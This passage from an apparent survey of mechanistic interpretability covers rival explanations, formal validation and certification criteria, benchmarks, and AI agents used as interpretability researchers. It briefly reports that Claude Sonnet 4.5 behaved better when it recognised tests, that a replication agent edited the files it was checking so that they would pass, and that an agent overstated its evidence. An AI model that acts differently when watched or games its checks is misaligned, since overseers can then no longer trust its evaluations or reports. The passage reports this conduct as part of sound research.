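Pluralists do not expect a single best explanation. Williams and colleagues criticise the ambition of "carving neural networks at their joints", which they find in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one. One researcher may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in an account of behaviour, while another explains the same firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, adds that practical considerations and people's interests determine where an explanation stops.

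Williams and colleagues use this to reject the charge, which they attribute to Hendrycks and Hiscott, that mechanistic research is reductionist. Mechanisms exist at every level, so a pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism. This is a fair reply about levels, but it doesn't show that any level has an explanation short enough to be useful.

Joshi and colleagues specify how the detail a description needs depends on its purpose. Sorting a model's activations into two classes requires only a description that keeps the classes linearly separable. Steering a concept requires knowing which group of dimensions holds it, but not what each dimension does. Editing a single fact requires identifying the individual elements, so a description can be good enough for sorting but too vague for editing.

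For a pluralist, progress means answering more kinds of question and working out how the answers fit together. Ricoeur took a similar view of texts, holding that a text can have several valid readings but that not every reading is valid. Pluralism is weakest when two explanations conflict at the same level. For example, one explanation may claim that Llama looks up the last digit of a sum, and another that it computes the digit by rotation. These claims describe different processes, and having different purposes would not make both true.

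Pluralism is more convincing as a view about which true explanations to give than as a replacement for truth. Williams and colleagues write that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. But causal understanding requires getting the causes right, so their standard still depends partly on truth.

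### Prediction and control

A strict pragmatist would judge an explanation only by whether it helps people predict and control the network, not by whether it is true. On this view, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms are equivalent only because they support the same predictions and interventions.

Neel Nanda co-wrote the 2023 papers on the clock algorithm and on illusions in subspace patching. At the end of 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety and measuring progress on a proxy task, an objective test that tracks this goal and can be run on today's models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

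Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know the circuit the model uses to detect tests.

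Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own work on sparse autoencoders, which occupied them for much of 2024. They measured success by how closely sparse features reconstructed the activations, but now think they learned little from these scores. They learned more from testing their prediction that classifiers built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. They also hold studies of toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because the findings may be quirks that do not carry over to frontier models. That standard would apply to much of the research on rival circuits.

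Nanda and colleagues are less radical than the strict pragmatist. They do not call reverse-engineering useless, and they accept a falsifiable prediction from an explanation as a proxy task. Someone testing the Explanatory View could run many of the same experiments, but Nanda and colleagues differ from that view in measuring progress by performance on tasks that matter. Other findings can build on this kind of progress if a method keeps working on new models, even if nobody agrees why it works.

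Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the risk of optimising for the proxy and losing sight of the goal. A lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could pass its benchmark and miss strategic deception. A commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many probably already do.

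Joshi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the task but fail at the real goal. In the Claude example, the 8% is a good estimate of how the model behaves outside tests only if subtracting the direction removed the model's recognition of tests and did little else. The figure is too high if the subtraction also made the model behave worse in some other way, and it may be too low if some recognition remained. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about what the direction does inside the model.

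## Which formal criteria can rank, merge or equate rival explanations?

Researchers who disagree about what explanations are for may still need a way to compare them. Since 2024, several teams have proposed different formal criteria for judging whether an explanation is acceptable, ranking acceptable explanations, determining whether two networks run the same algorithm, and working out how many experiments a claim needs. None of these criteria merges two rival explanations in the way that Wu and colleagues' proof did for group multiplication.

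### Admitting an explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrow a technique from software analysis that approximates what a program does to make it easier to check. They divide a network into successive steps and require the proposed algorithm to have the same number. An abstraction map translates the activations after each step into the algorithm's symbols, and a concretisation map translates symbols back into activations. The explanation must satisfy four axioms, each of which allows the network and the algorithm to mismatch on a share ε of inputs.

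| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The algorithm, from the beginning to step *i* | The network's translated state after step *i* |
| Component equivalence | Only step *i* of the algorithm, starting from the network's translated state | The network's translated state after step *i* |
| Prefix replaceability | The algorithm up to step *i*, then the rest of the network | The network's usual output |
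| Component replaceability | The network, with the algorithm replacing only step *i* | The network's usual output |

The two prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on up to 20% of them, and checking each step separately would not reveal this.

The axioms can reject an explanation whose outputs are all correct. For example, the smallest error-free circuit for the hand-built XOR network gets neuron R wrong on one of the four inputs, so a map that reads R directly has an error rate of 25%.

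They can also separate some accounts that interchange interventions cannot. Suppose a network stores 1/*x* for a positive input *x*, and an analyst claims that it stores *x* itself. Swapping in the stored value from another input has the effect predicted by both accounts. But the analyst's account fails if the map from the stored value to *x* has to be linear. For *x* = 1, 2 and 4, the network stores *s* = 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The only linear rule that recovers 1 and 2 is 3 − 2*s*, which gives 2.5 instead of 4. If any map is allowed, it can compute 1/*s*, and the analyst's account passes. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with flexible alignment maps. Palumbo and colleagues expect analysts to prefer accounts that keep the maps simple, but their axioms don't measure simplicity.

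Their main example is a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. The formulas look like (*x*₀ or *x*₁) and (*x*₁ or not *x*₂), but with ten clauses and up to five variables. The network is right 99.76% of the time. In the team's explanation, the first layer groups the symbols into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula against the 32 possible assignments to five variables. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

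Palumbo and colleagues compared two accounts of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if at least one of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also cover cases where a satisfying assignment makes a neuron less active. The table gives upper 95% confidence limits for the error rates.

| Test | Decision trees | Simple lists |
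|---|---|---|
| The predicted states of the 34 neurons differ from the real ones | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Inserting the predicted states changes the network's answer | 1.28% | 0.29% |

The decision trees describe the neurons better than the lists do, but the lists are better at preserving the network's answers. This is possible because one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so mistakes about the others often don't change the answer. An explanation has to satisfy all four axioms at the same ε, so it is ranked by its largest error. The decision trees rank higher on this measure, although a researcher who tested only outputs would have chosen the lists.

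The error rates also depend on how the analyst translates between symbols and activations. When Palumbo and colleagues inserted the predicted states, they set active neurons to 2, although anything above 0.5 counts as active. Without this amplification, the network's answer changed on 24.9% of formulas for the decision trees and 13.5% for the lists.

Whether the clock algorithm for modular addition passes also depends on how states are compared. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had tested its steps one at a time but not in sequence. Palumbo and colleagues ran the missing tests on the same network, and the algorithm passed with an error rate below 0.04%. For the middle step, they counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they instead compared the values after rounding them to one decimal place, that step failed on every input. The clock and pizza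 algorithms differ in this step, so passing the more lenient comparison gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

More than one explanation can satisfy the axioms. With suitable maps, both XOR algorithms would pass without errors in the hand-built network. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They warn that in a network with parallel branches, a redundant copy of a computation can prevent the replacement tests from revealing a mistaken step in the explanation, much as backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation. They outline a version that replaces several components at once, but nobody can yet compute it efficiently.

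### Equating explanations without writing them down

Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they generate a sample by taking a network whose circuit for the task is known and altering components outside that circuit. These changes should leave the algorithm intact, so each altered network is another implementation of it, even if the algorithm itself is unknown.

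They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If networks 1 and 2 run different algorithms, network 1 should resemble its own variants more than it resembles network 2. If they run the same algorithm, either comparison should be equally likely to come out closer. Each round makes this comparison once from each side, and the score, called congruity, is

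congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

where *n* is the number of rounds and *s* counts how often a network was closer to its own variant. In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If a network's own variant is closer in 104 of them, the score is 1 − |1.04 − 1|, or 0.96. If it is closer in 195, the score is 0.05.

Adding the two sides together can produce a misleading score. Suppose network 1 is always closer to its own variant but network 2 never is, perhaps because altering it changes its activations a lot. Then *s*/*n* is 1 and the congruity is a perfect 1, although neither side's results look like chance. Reporting the two sides separately would reveal this.

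Sun and Toneva first tested the congruity score on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it seems to measure degrees of similarity.

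Sun and Toneva then tested the indirect object task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. The scores matched this split, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. The results suggest that researchers could explain the task in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

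A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and punctuation at the end of a sentence, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions. Scores in this range are hard to interpret because the sorting algorithms, known to differ, scored nearly as high on average.

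The method needs a circuit before it can produce variants, so the result may depend on the choices of whoever found that circuit. It also can't show that an explanation is correct. If researchers have misunderstood the smaller Pythia model, high congruity would lead them to misunderstand the larger one too. But the method could help compare rival explanations of one network if researchers built a small network for each rival, as Sun and Toneva did for their six algorithms, and checked which of these the trained network matched.

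### Certifying a claim

A team led by Diaoxuan He (a different team from the He and colleagues who studied group multiplication) asked how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, consider all the mechanisms that would make the claim false. They pick the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real mechanism and calculate how much evidence an average experiment provides against it:

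*D*\* = the average of ln[P(result | real mechanism) / P(result | nearest falsifying mechanism)]

They call this the information distance. If several kinds of experiment are available, *D*\* refers to the mixture that makes the distance largest.

A certificate is a procedure that has at most probability α of asserting a false claim. He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to eventually assert a true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/*D*\* trials on average. Roughly, an error rate of 0.05 requires evidence of 20 to 1, and ln 20 is about 3.0. If each trial contributes *D*\* = 0.1, this takes at least 30 trials. They describe a procedure that approaches this minimum as α becomes very small. At α = 0.05, their tests of circuits in recurrent networks and GPT-2 models typically took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

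When *D*\* is zero, as it is when an explanation is not identifiable, no number of trials is enough to tell the explanations apart. But the distance also depends on the experiment. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a simple feed-forward chain whose outputs after two updates depend on the input in exactly the same way. Experiments that only set the input and read that output can never distinguish the two networks. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

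They applied the theory to claims that some small set of components carries the answer. Each trial is an interchange intervention on those components, and succeeds if the network then gives the partner input's answer. If the best set succeeds with probability μ and the claim requires more than τ, the distance is

*D*\* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − τ)]

For a threshold of 90%, a set that succeeds 98% of the time needs at least 58 trials on average. A set that succeeds 91% of the time needs at least 5,200, because the number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold.

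The team trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence so far contains an odd number of 1s, and all were 100% accurate. At a threshold of 90%, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. For the indirect object task, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, all among the four S-Inhibition Heads in the 2022 circuit. Five other models with the same architecture, which differed from each other only in random seed, needed two heads each.

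He and colleagues then tested 223 claims of the form "at most *k* heads suffice" in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions, and the number fell within the predicted range for 89%. The other three claims all had a threshold of 98%, and their most-tested sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time. These claims may well be true, but the success rates were too close to the threshold to certify them within the limit of 200,000 interventions.

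Researchers usually estimate success on a batch of prompts and check whether the estimate exceeds the threshold. In the team's simulations, claims whose true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold passed this check 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still passed 16% of the time with 2,000.

A certificate that some set of three heads suffices doesn't show that the set is unique, or even that three is the smallest number. To show that no smaller set would work, the researchers had to rule out every individual head and every pair, which took up to about 330,000 interventions per model. Together, the two kinds of certificate established the exact minimum size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Even then, several sets of that size may work. In one recurrent network partway through training, three different sets each exceeded the 90% threshold.

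Showing that a circuit is unique requires a separate search. In each of the five models that differ only in seed, a test of all 10,296 pairs of heads found exactly one sufficient pair. For GPT-2 small, the team showed that its set of three heads is unique among subsets of the 14 most influential heads, but this doesn't cover most of the 487,344 sets of three that can be formed from the model's 144 heads. Two analysts could therefore hold valid certificates for different circuits in the same network.

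The same caution applies to He and colleagues' experiment on refusals. They certified that each of five models has a direction in its activations whose removal makes the model stop refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. They conclude that refusals "depend on one direction", but the certificate doesn't establish whether removing another direction would work as well. Their certificates also concern where a network carries information, not which algorithm uses it.

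### Ranking explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several traditions in the philosophy of science and give formulas for most of them.

Precision is higher for explanations that make riskier predictions. It is the average logarithm of the probability that an explanation gives to the results, assuming that the explanation is true. Suppose an intervention on the text about Ann and her friends could produce "jam", "ale", "pie" or "tea". An explanation that predicts "jam" with certainty has a precision of 0 bits. One that gives all four words equal probability has a precision of log₂(1/4), or −2 bits. Precision doesn't depend on the actual results, so a confident but false explanation can still have high precision. Accuracy does depend on them, because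 it is the probability that an explanation gives to the actual results. If the result is "tea", the first explanation has an accuracy of 0 and the second has an accuracy of 1/4.

Unification measures whether an explanation connects separate observations. It compares the probability of the observations together with the product of their separate probabilities:

unification = average of log[P(all observations) / (P(observation 1) × P(observation 2) × …)]

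For example, suppose an account holds that one head serves both task A and task B, so each model fails at both or neither, and that half of all models fail. The probability of a joint failure is then 1/2, whereas the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the connection is worth log₂ 2, or one bit. A joint success gives the same result.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a single feature from a list of about a million, and another uses three features from a list of 64. The first description uses fewer entities, but the second is shorter, because identifying one feature among a million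 takes about 20 bits and identifying three among 64 takes 3 × 6, or 18 (ignoring how strongly each feature is active). Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring simplicity in bits instead of active features solved several problems with autoencoders, including how long to make the list. But they consider the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

They consider three virtues most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data collected after it was proposed. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its fit by more than it adds to its complexity. For instance, an exception that gains two bits of fit but takes five bits to state isn't worth adding.

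The paper begins with the dispute over group multiplication, but it rates methods rather than the two accounts in that dispute. It rates circuit research well for making testable causal claims but poorly for unification, because researchers usually study each circuit alone and give no credit for components that several tasks share. Compact proofs do better because they measure both how accurate an explanation is and how much work it saves.

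In this dispute, the joint account of Wu and colleagues would probably rank highest on the virtues. It makes riskier predictions than either older account, because it assigns different scores to wrong answers that both older accounts score equally. It also connects the two earlier findings about neurons. Whether it is simpler depends on the measure. The framework has no weights for cases where the virtues favour different accounts, and Madison's ten principles for judging readings of a text have much the same limitation.

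### Where the criteria conflict

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that accuracy and simplicity can conflict. In the network that checks logical formulas, the decision trees describe the neurons more accurately, but the lists are easier to understand. The axioms favour the decision trees, though someone who strongly prefers simplicity would choose the lists.

Riskier predictions can take more trials to certify. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads succeeds 90.5% of the time and the best set of four 98.2%. If a set must succeed at least 90% of the time to suffice, certifying that three heads suffice takes at least about 19,000 trials on average, while certifying four takes only about 55. A team that can run only a limited number of trials therefore has a reason to claim that four heads suffice, although the stronger claim that three suffice is more informative to other researchers.

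Equivalence can conflict with precision. For example, a researcher who treats all sorting algorithms as equivalent can apply a finding to more networks but can predict less about each one. McCracken and colleagues' common template for modular addition has the same drawback.

### Does any criterion make findings cumulative?

The axioms do well on two of the three tests of a cumulative finding, reuse and refutation, if a team publishes its maps along with its algorithm. They also help with correction, because each step gets its own error rate. Palumbo and colleagues could, for example, replace their account of the 34 neurons and keep their account of how the network groups symbols into clauses. The axioms do less well on the third test, absorption into a better account, because they do not show why an older explanation worked as well as it did.

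Interpretive equivalence is mainly useful for reusing findings, because it indicates which other networks they may apply to. A later study could overturn a judgment of equivalence, but the judgment doesn't specify an algorithm that a better explanation could incorporate.

Certified claims are especially safe to reuse because their error rate holds whatever explanation later researchers adopt. The certificate can't provide a better theory of the indirect object task, but any such theory would still have to be consistent with the finding that three S-Inhibition Heads are usually enough to change the answer.

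Of the four proposals, only the virtues directly favor absorption, because they include unification. They are less useful for refutation, since two researchers can weigh the same virtues differently and each keep their preferred account. So none of the proposals passes all three tests alone. Even the joint account of group multiplication depended on a proof specific to those networks, which no general criterion could have provided.

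## Which research practices would let findings build on one another?

Formal criteria are useful only if researchers publish enough detail for others to apply them, and someone does. Much of the checking in mechanistic interpretability is informal. For example, a commenter on the forum LessWrong tested the 2022 indirect object circuit in a different way and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Lan and colleagues cite this as the kind of useful evidence that later researchers can easily miss because it never becomes a paper.

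### Reviewing work after publication

One proposal is a public platform for continuous review, where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time. When the same problem kept appearing, users would write a guideline about it, which anyone could challenge with evidence. The platform would also track what each claim depends on, down to a particular plot. If an assumption proved false, everyone following a claim that relied on it would get a warning. On such a platform, readers of the coset account of group multiplication could have learned that its interventions had similar effects in networks without exact cosets.

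Biology and medicine have comparable standards. Since 2001, MIAME has listed the minimum information biologists should report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it. GRADE rates how certain the evidence for a medical conclusion is. Fields can therefore agree on such rules, but Lan and colleagues give no figures on how much the rules improved research.

They also warn against treating guidelines as a checklist for correctness, because a study can pass every item and still be wrong. Their invented example is an audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study's data, code and baselines are sound, but it measures success only by the probability of the word "urgent". If a patch raised the probabilities of both "urgent" and "non-urgent" from 20% to 40%, at the expense of other words, the study would count this as a success even though the two words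 were still equally likely. The auditors catch this by recomputing the results with the logit difference between the two words.

The platform does not exist yet and would need many active users. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's work currently brings little prestige, but they hope public portfolios of reviews and replications would help.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

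An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal claim to follow from the evidence. For example, to conclude from a successful patch that the model normally uses a head, researchers must assume that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers for such assumptions, including the 2022 paper on the indirect object circuit. One person coded each paper on four questions:

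| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what identifies it? | None did. Two made an explicit causal claim without this, and eight an implicit one. |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None had a section for them. Six discussed them partially and four not at all. |
| Does the paper test whether the claim could fail? | None had a full test. Three had a partial one. |
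| Does a score such as faithfulness stand in for the assumptions? | Yes in five papers, partly in three, and no in two. |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both mainly critiques of existing methods.

Some of the audit's codes are debatable. For example, it records no test of this kind for the indirect object paper, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would show their circuit to be incomplete, and found some. That search tested one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu say the paper needed.

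Ten papers cannot show how common the problem is, especially because Lin and Liu chose them deliberately. Even a random sample of ten would leave considerable doubt. If a quarter of all papers had a section on assumptions, such a sample would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The audit does show that prominent papers using several different methods lacked such a section.

A follow-up on 30 papers is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and other basic details. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but an abstract would rarely show whether the main text has one. The coders also agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26).

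Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions and, for each, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it. They recognise that this could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to check whether the tests have any substance.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true mechanism of most networks, so researchers can't check explanations against it. They can avoid this problem by building a network to run a chosen program. A compiler called Tracr translates simple programs directly into transformer weights, but those weights look unlike the ones that training produces. InterpBench is therefore a collection of test networks trained to imitate the compiled ones. The training requires that swapping an activation have the effect that the program implies, and it penalizes contributions from components outside the intended circuit.

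The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, includes one network of this type and four ordinary language models. It fixes the tasks and the partner sentences used in interchanges, and keeps some test data private. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm.

For circuits in ordinary models, the benchmark measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes. One of its scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. For the network with a known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. The table compares some of the methods on the indirect object task.

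| Method | Match to the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from perfect faithfulness in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, swapped activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimate in several steps, swapped activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

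Exact patching was best at reproducing GPT-2 small's behaviour but did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit in a constructed network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, because it is slow, and that it can miss joint effects, because it tests each edge separately. The small sample seems the more likely reason, since the gradient methods can miss joint effects for the same reason. The benchmark has only one known circuit, so it is hard to tell whether the faithfulness score is misleading or the constructed network is unusual.

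In the other track, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

In a 2025 competition that used the benchmark, several teams built on these results by combining or refining the existing methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One entry averaged the edge scores of four methods. Another resampled the data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Some of the gains were small. On a second score, which rewards circuits for performing the task well, the best result for indirect objects in GPT-2 small rose from 2.30 to 2.43.

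This is cumulative progress in methods, but it may not make the explanations more accurate. None of the new circuit methods has a reported score on the known circuit. In the other track, the only competing team improved its results partly by using non-linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues had shown can fit an algorithm even to an untrained network. However, the private test for indirect objects uses new names, and testing on new names exposed the false fit in Sutter and colleagues' study.

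### From finding circuits to explaining them

A method can find the right components without explaining what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a test of how well a method explains components. It contains 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components, and the programs that the networks implement show what each component does. For example, one network computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

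They used the benchmark to test AI agents, language models that can plan experiments and run code. Each agent receives a circuit and a few examples of its behaviour. For each component, it records activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal with an ablation or an interchange. If the test fails, the agent can try again, up to three times. It then assigns the component one of five labels and describes the whole task.

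Khan and colleagues also tried three of the language models on a circuit with ten components in Llama-3-8B, which adds three numbers.

| Model running the agent | Correct labels, known circuits | Correct task descriptions, known circuits | Correct descriptions of Llama's ten components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 |

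The labels are an easy test, since always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. Task descriptions are harder, and Gemini did best on those but worst on Llama. It often inferred that a component caused the answer because the component's output was correlated with the answer.

One circuit isn't enough to show how well success on InterpBench carries over to language models, particularly since Khan and colleagues wrote the reference answers for Llama themselves. But the gap has a plausible explanation. InterpBench's training discourages contributions from outside the circuit, whereas the Llama circuit includes redundant heads and components that look important but have little effect. The benchmark's circuits also average only two components. A method that fails on them has a clear problem, but passing is weak evidence that it will work on a language model.

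### Rerunning published work

The group Second Look Research aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. AI agents could make such checks much cheaper. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads a study, reruns its code and tests whether the findings hold on new data or models. They applied it to 10 repositories by human researchers and 20 by AI agents.

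More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. The checks also cover problems such as missing packages and repetitive code, and a failure in any one of three runs counted, so this figure doesn't measure how many findings were wrong. Some failures were more serious. One AI-written study measured its circuit on the first 20 examples and did not report this. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset. One human-written repository lacked the code for two of the experiments reported in its paper.

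The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they had missed. It usually took less than half an hour on the AI-written projects and about an hour on the human-written ones, while the reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project. However, the reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

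Repeating an analysis with an AI model may not provide independent evidence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain six circuits that human researchers had already described. The agent often reached similar conclusions. But when they asked the model about the indirect object circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory.

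To test whether the agent relied on this memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70% of the mix was scrambled, so the agent was using the evidence, but memory or guesswork may have helped at lower noise levels. Khan and colleagues left the indirect object task out of their benchmark for this reason.

The agent also cast doubt on an earlier finding by human researchers that head 2.6 in Pythia-160M attends to the previous token. The agent did not consistently find this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

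### Will AI agents multiply rival explanations?

Agents can produce explanations faster than people can check them, and some of their conclusions are badly supported. In Bai and colleagues' sample, an agent replicating the indirect object study concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Khan and colleagues gave 31 circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it how to proceed. It ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it did not load the network. Its task descriptions were as accurate as the structured agent's, so a benchmark that scored only the final answer would not have revealed the missing tests.

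Agents can also help choose between explanations. Haklay and colleagues devised a way to test explanations without knowing the correct one. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The test therefore scores a proposed grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the human researchers' published grouping scored 0.16. Over repeated runs, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but the best scored 0.30.

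None of these studies measured whether agents increase or reduce the number of surviving explanations in a field. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models' hypotheses usually fitted their observations, but the tests were often incomplete or failed to run. If that pattern persists, agents will add explanations faster than they eliminate them. The models in these studies are no longer the newest, and better coding may already have removed some of the failures. A more direct experiment would give an agent two published rival explanations and score it on whether it finds and runs a test that distinguishes between them.

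### A reporting template for one claim

Researchers can also make such tests easier by stating in advance where their explanation and its rivals disagree. For example, the experiment proposed below would test how the S-Inhibition Heads encode the position of the repeated name in the indirect object task. The expected values come from Wang and colleagues' earlier interventions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
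| Target behaviour | GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". |
| Claim | The four S-Inhibition Heads encode whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". |
| Assumptions | (1) Patching these heads does not activate an unused pathway. (2) Extra words in the partner sentence do not disturb the heads in some other way. |
| Settings to try | Several sentence templates, with both the logit difference and the probability difference. Report every combination. |
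| Rival considered | The heads encode the distance between the two mentions of the name. |
| Prediction on which they differ | Patch in the heads' outputs from "When Mary and John went to the big old store, John gave a drink to". The claim predicts a logit difference that stays near 3.55. The rival predicts about −0.99. |
| What would refute the claim | An average below 1.28, the midpoint between the two predictions, while the control below shows little change. |

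The two mentions of "John" are six tokens apart in the original sentence and eight in the longer one. In the original, "Mary" is eight tokens before the second "John". If the heads encode distance, the patch should steer the model away from "Mary". If they encode the order around "and", the patch should change nothing, because "John" comes after "and" in both sentences.

A control can test the second assumption. Starting the partner sentence with "Last night, when Mary and John" adds words without changing the distance or the order, so both accounts predict no effect. A large drop would mean that the extra words themselves disturb the heads. The first assumption needs a separate check, such as looking for later neurons that the patch pushes outside their normal range.

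Reporting every combination of settings lets others calculate how often the conclusion changes, as Mahale's test for "filable" claims requires.

### Could standards come too early?

Some researchers may object that the field is too young for fixed rules. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) calls the field arguably "pre-paradigmatic" and says it still needs a clearer idea of what counts as an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues raise a related concern about concentrating on a few standard networks. Doing so makes results easier to compare, but it could reward methods that fail on the models that matter for safety.

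Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They expect general techniques such as activation patching to last even as particular tools change. They also think early drafts would help by showing where researchers disagree. Mueller and colleagues likewise call their benchmark "living" and plan to update it.

These replies work better for rules about what to report than for rules about which method to use. The medical audit that Lan and colleagues describe rejects a study for using probability instead of the logit difference. That is reasonable when the question is whether the model prefers one label to another, but a general rule could exclude studies of other questions. Similarly, requiring everyone in 2022 to ablate whole heads, as Wang and colleagues did, might have discouraged the later work on individual edges. A rule requiring authors to describe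 their ablations precisely would have needed no revision, and would have made it easier to compare the seven procedures that Miller and colleagues examined, no two of which were alike.
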